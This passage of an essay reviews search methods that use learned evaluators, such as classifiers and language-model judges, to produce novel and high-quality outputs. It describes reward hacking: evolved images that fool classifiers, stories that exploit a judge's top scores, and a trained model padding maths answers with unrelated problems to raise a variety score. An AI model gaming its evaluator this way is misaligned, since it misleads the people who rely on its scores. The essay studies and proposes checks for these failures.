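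Later researchers tried rewarding difference alone, an approach called novelty search. It still needs a measure of difference, and worthless outputs can easily satisfy simple measures. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) reviews many attempts to express novelty or interestingness as a formula and concludes that optimizing such formulas often backfires, for example by producing many solutions that differ only superficially.

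The Innovation Engine replaces the hand-made measure with a neural network that recognizes meaningful differences, so a church and an obelisk count as different but two patches of static count as nearly the same. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune built a simple version in 2015, using a classifier trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. The archive had a cell for each kind of object, and the quality score was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed that object.

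Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016), in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, extended the method to solid objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences. After 2.5 million evaluations, the better of two long runs had found an object with an average confidence above 0.85 for 18.2% of the categories. Progress often stalled on categories such as individual dog breeds.

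Twenty-three people, recruited through social media, also judged whether the evolved objects resembled their assigned categories. Each of 20 questions showed three objects: one that the classifier had confidently assigned to a category, one that it had assigned to the same category with moderate confidence, and one from another category. Participants ranked the three by how much they resembled the first category. As a group, they never ranked the object from the other category first. This is decent evidence that the classifier's confidence reflected a resemblance people could see, but the questions covered only categories in which the search had succeeded. Participants also judged only resemblance, not whether an object was worth making. The search had already found some tricks that raised the classifier's confidence, such as showing several bananas or matchsticks at once.

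### Pictures of nothing

The same kind of search could also produce meaningless pictures with very high scores. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images for all 1,000 categories, hoping people would recognize the results. The classifier's median confidence reached 88%, about the same as for real photographs. But people couldn't recognize many of the images, including some that the classifier labeled with more than 99.99% confidence. Even images that looked like television static scored at least 99% in 45 categories.

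Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns the features that distinguish one category from the others, not necessarily all the features of the object. Their "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. These features are enough to tell photographs of starfish and baseballs from other photographs, so the classifier didn't need to learn the rest. The researchers also entered evolved images in a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted and displayed them. The judges presumably liked something about the images that the classifier's confidence didn't measure.

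As one of two defences, Nguyen and colleagues labelled the fooling images as a separate category and retrained the classifier on them. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, even though fooling images eventually made up a quarter of the training data. For the photograph classifier, one round cut its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88% to 12%.

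However, the retrained photograph classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like, in the fooling category. Picbreeder's program draws pictures the same way the search did, and the classifier had apparently learned to recognize that way of drawing, whether or not the picture made sense. If it had been used as a judge, it would have rejected much of the work in that style, including good pictures.

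The other defence was to average the confidence of three classifiers with different designs. The search still found images that scored at least 90% in 231 categories. These classifiers are all far weaker than current models, so the results are weak evidence about today's evaluators. The cause still matters, though, because a reward model also learns only what separates the better outputs from the worse ones in its training data.

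### Stories and poems

A classifier can score a picture of a banana but has no category for a good story, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used a language model instead. Each text's score was the probability the model assigned to "yes" when prompted to judge whether the text was a high-quality story on the topic. After 2,000 rounds, the sum of the best scores from each cell of the archive was higher than with any of the simpler methods.

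People's ratings were less favourable. Six of the paper's co-authors and their colleagues rated texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They also sorted the texts into categories, such as romance, horror or neither. Together, the ratings and categories gave a combined measure of quality and variety, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Quality | Quality and variety combined |
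| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed prompt, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Search with an archive | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| Search for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Random search | 3.30 | 0.606 |

Searching with an archive did better than searching for quality alone, but no better than repeatedly asking for stories with the same prompt. That prompt had an advantage because it contained three examples that the researchers had chosen for their variety. With only 15 texts per method, the small differences mean little. The results support using an archive when searching, but they don't show that the search improved on a good prompt.

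The researchers also suspected reward hacking, where the search finds ways to raise the score without improving the texts. People's ratings generally rose with the model's scores, but not among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. An archive that always keeps the higher-scoring text will tend to fill with texts in that range.

The gap between the evaluator's scores and people's ratings was larger when the search started without hand-written examples. The evaluator's total was only slightly lower, possibly by chance, but people's average quality rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. Using a larger language model to write the stories raised people's ratings from 3.43 to 4.03 but did not raise the evaluator's total.

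The grid limits what such a search can discover. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and placed them in 25 cells that combined five forms with five moods. The archive's ratings totalled 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 separately written poems. But GPT-4 had to classify every poem as a haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn, whichever was closest. A free-verse poem would have had to compete with, say, ballads. The story search had the same limitation, since nothing steered it toward a first-person narrator unless someone made narration one of the grid's dimensions.

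### Choosing what to learn next

OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough for a separate AI agent to learn. An agent in a simulated world can attempt endless tasks, most too hard or too easy. An earlier method chose tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, a sign that it was learning. But an agent can go on learning trivial tasks indefinitely, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different positions. The language model therefore judges which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and OMNI makes the boring ones 1,000 times less likely to be chosen.

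Zhang, Lehman and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the player. They counted a task as learned if the player succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
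| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

The player trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. A version given the correct labels for which tasks were boring did hardly any better, so a better judge than the language model, GPT-3, would have made little difference on this test.

The test was easy in one important way because the boring tasks were repetitions of the interesting ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. In further tests, they were combinations of two interesting tasks or the same task in different words. GPT-3 could evidently recognize near-duplicates, but these experiments didn't test whether it could tell promising new kinds of task from pointless ones, which is much harder. The game also checked whether the player had succeeded, so a poor choice of task could waste practice but not make a failure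 look like a success.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) gave the language model more freedom by having it write the code for each task, including the simulated world and the test for success. The archive stores the tasks that a simulated robot has learned and those it has failed. The program picks one of these tasks at random, finds the most similar ones, and asks the model for a new task that is interesting and not too hard. After the model writes the code, a second check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. The program discards a task that fails the check before the robot tries it, so later tasks cannot build on it.

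### Evolution with only an AI judge

Some recent systems use no objective test. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, had one model split a request into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A second model proposed four solutions. The judge, GPT-4o, marked which requirements each solution met and commented on what was wrong. The second model then used the comments to revise the better solutions.

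After three rounds on software projects, the share of requirements met had risen from 48.5% to 61.9%, but the share of projects that met every requirement had fallen from 3.64% to 1.82%. That fall is consistent with a drop from two projects to one out of 55, which could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished software.

On a test of general abilities, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. Those scores came from the same judge that guided the search, so they can't show whether the answers improved by any other standard. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge gave similar scores when they added visual noise to charts, but a judge with a constant bias would be just as consistent. They report no human ratings. Three rounds are too few to show how a long search would affect the judge's errors. In the experiment on rubrics, the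 stronger judge's score for medical answers began to fall only after about 240 training steps.

The judge's written comments mattered as well as its scores. When the second model received only the scores, the result on a chart-drawing test dropped from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100. In this design, a judge's preferences therefore affect both which variations the search produces and which ones it keeps.

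### Three ways to fail, and how to notice

Someone inspecting the outputs of a failing search may see nonsense that the evaluator has counted as novelty. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in varied ways. An exact check compared the final answer with the right one. A separate score measured variety using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For two solutions whose embeddings have a similarity of s, the simplest form of this score is

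variety = 1 − s².

Two ordinary solutions to the same problem might have a similarity of 0.95 and so a variety of about 0.10. If adding unrelated text to one of them lowers the similarity to 0.5, the variety rises to 0.75. The model learned to add such text. In one solution, it correctly worked out how many coins a girl had, then went on to an unrelated problem about powers of 5.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by giving less credit for variety when a response had little to do with the question. The model then answered a question about the breaks in Bobby's working day and padded the response with a new problem about Bobby's dog. The padding stopped only when they replaced the exact check with a reward model that scored the entire response. In this case, the learned evaluator was harder to exploit than the exact check because the check covered only the final answer.

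To detect this failure, a developer can remove the suspicious part and score the output again. If the output is just as correct but its novelty score drops sharply, the removed part was padding. Before the search begins, the developer can also add deliberate nonsense to the evaluator's input, such as scrambled sentences or passages from unrelated documents. If the evaluator rates these highly, a long search will probably find something like them. The developer should repeat the test with new kinds of nonsense after every fix, since the dog problem got past the first fix.

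A search may also fail by producing sensible outputs that are mostly variations on one or two ideas. Chen and colleagues asked a model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After training on quality alone, it named Tokyo 97 times. When they added a reward for the average distance between answers, it named New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. Average distance can favour such clusters. For four answers on a line from 0 to 1, it is 0.67 if two are at each end, but 0.56 if they are evenly spaced. Rewarding a measure that extends the formula above to larger groups and penalizes any near-duplicates produced 11 cities, although Budapest still came up 45 times.

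A simple check of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs are of the same kind. For the cities, it was 94% with quality alone, 38% with average distance and 29% with the last measure. For stories, people would first have to sort a sample into groups they choose themselves, because a search can fill every cell of its own grid without becoming more varied in any other way. If outputs from late in a run fall into the same groups as early ones, the search has probably stopped finding new kinds.

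A failure is hardest to see when the outputs are sensible and varied and their scores keep rising, but people like them no better than before. A developer can check for this by asking people who did not build the system to choose between early and late outputs without knowing which is which. If people truly prefer the later output 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give a good chance of detecting it. The sample should cover the whole range of scores, since the problem with the spy stories appeared only at the very top.

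However, flat human ratings don't prove that a search has failed. The circus managers in Berg's study undervalued unconventional acts, and a similar panel might miss a search's progress. Asking other creators as well as managers would help distinguish a bad evaluator from a conservative panel.

### Steps that do not resemble the discovery

These checks examine what a search has kept, so they can't reveal what it threw away too early. This danger is central to Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that a great discovery depends on a chain of earlier ones, which they call stepping stones. These usually don't resemble the final discovery, and nobody could have known at the time where they would lead. A search that keeps only what scores high on present worth, or on closeness to a distant goal, will therefore discard many of them.

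The steps that lead to an invention may not resemble it. Early electronic computers, for example, relied on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes, such as radio. On Picbreeder, Stanley evolved a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. Anyone selecting pictures for their resemblance to a car would have thrown the face away. Lehman and Stanley found the same effect in simulated robots that had to get through a maze. Robots scored on closeness to the exit tended to get stuck in dead ends near it. Rewarding robots simply for ending up somewhere new solved a hard maze far more often.

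The historical examples are weak because people remember vacuum tubes for what they led to, and probably far more odd inventions led nowhere. The argument is still strong against judging early steps by their resemblance to a distant goal, but it doesn't show that novelty alone is a good guide. A maze has a limited number of places to end up, whereas there are vastly more possible stories than any archive could hold, so a search for stories must reject most of what it could keep.

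OMNI is based on the hope that a learned measure of interestingness can avoid part of the problem, because it doesn't require an output to resemble any particular goal. People can often sense that something has potential without knowing where it will lead, and language models are trained on a great deal of what people wrote about things that interested them.

But much of that writing came after people knew which ideas had mattered. A model can learn from it that vacuum tubes were important without learning to recognize the next invention of that kind. Gangloff's AI judge, for example, did little better than chance at identifying the main definitions, which are valuable for what they make possible.

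It might help to judge an output by what it leads to. Lehman and colleagues did something like this in their search for 3D objects. Each time a variation of an object failed to improve any cell of the archive, the program became less likely to choose that object's cell again, and a success reset the cell's chances to the maximum. This improved the results more than adding broad categories such as "dog" to help the search reach particular breeds, although both helped. The method finds stepping stones by trying them, so it can work even if the evaluator can't identify promising objects. But it counts only improvements that the classifier can score, and it can abandon an object whose value would take many steps to appear.

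The criterion for what is interesting can also change during the search. Lehman and colleagues call their own system exploratory, in Boden's terms, because its criterion stays fixed. In *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2013), a system that designs spaceships for arcade games pauses between rounds to train a neural network, which supplies a new measure of difference for the next round. The search can then detect differences that its first measure missed. The new measure doesn't show which differences are valuable, however, and as with Jennings's critic that revises its own standards, changing the standard doesn't necessarily improve it.

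How strictly a search applies its evaluator may matter as much as how good the evaluator is. Suppose a discovery takes five steps, and each step independently has a 30% chance of scoring in the top tenth of its round and a 90% chance of scoring in the top half. A search that keeps only the top tenth of each round will keep all five steps about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). A search that keeps the top half will do so about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but it has to store and develop five times as many outputs per round. An evaluator that can recognize only nonsense and near-duplicates, as GPT-3 did for OMNI, could still be good enough for the looser search.

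Researchers could test whether an evaluator recognizes stepping stones. They would keep a random sample of the outputs it rejected, let the search build on them as often as on the approved ones, and record the ancestry of each later output. After a long run, people would rate the final outputs without knowing their ancestry. If the rejected outputs had led to highly rated work as often as the approved ones, the evaluator's judgments of what was interesting would have contributed nothing to the search.
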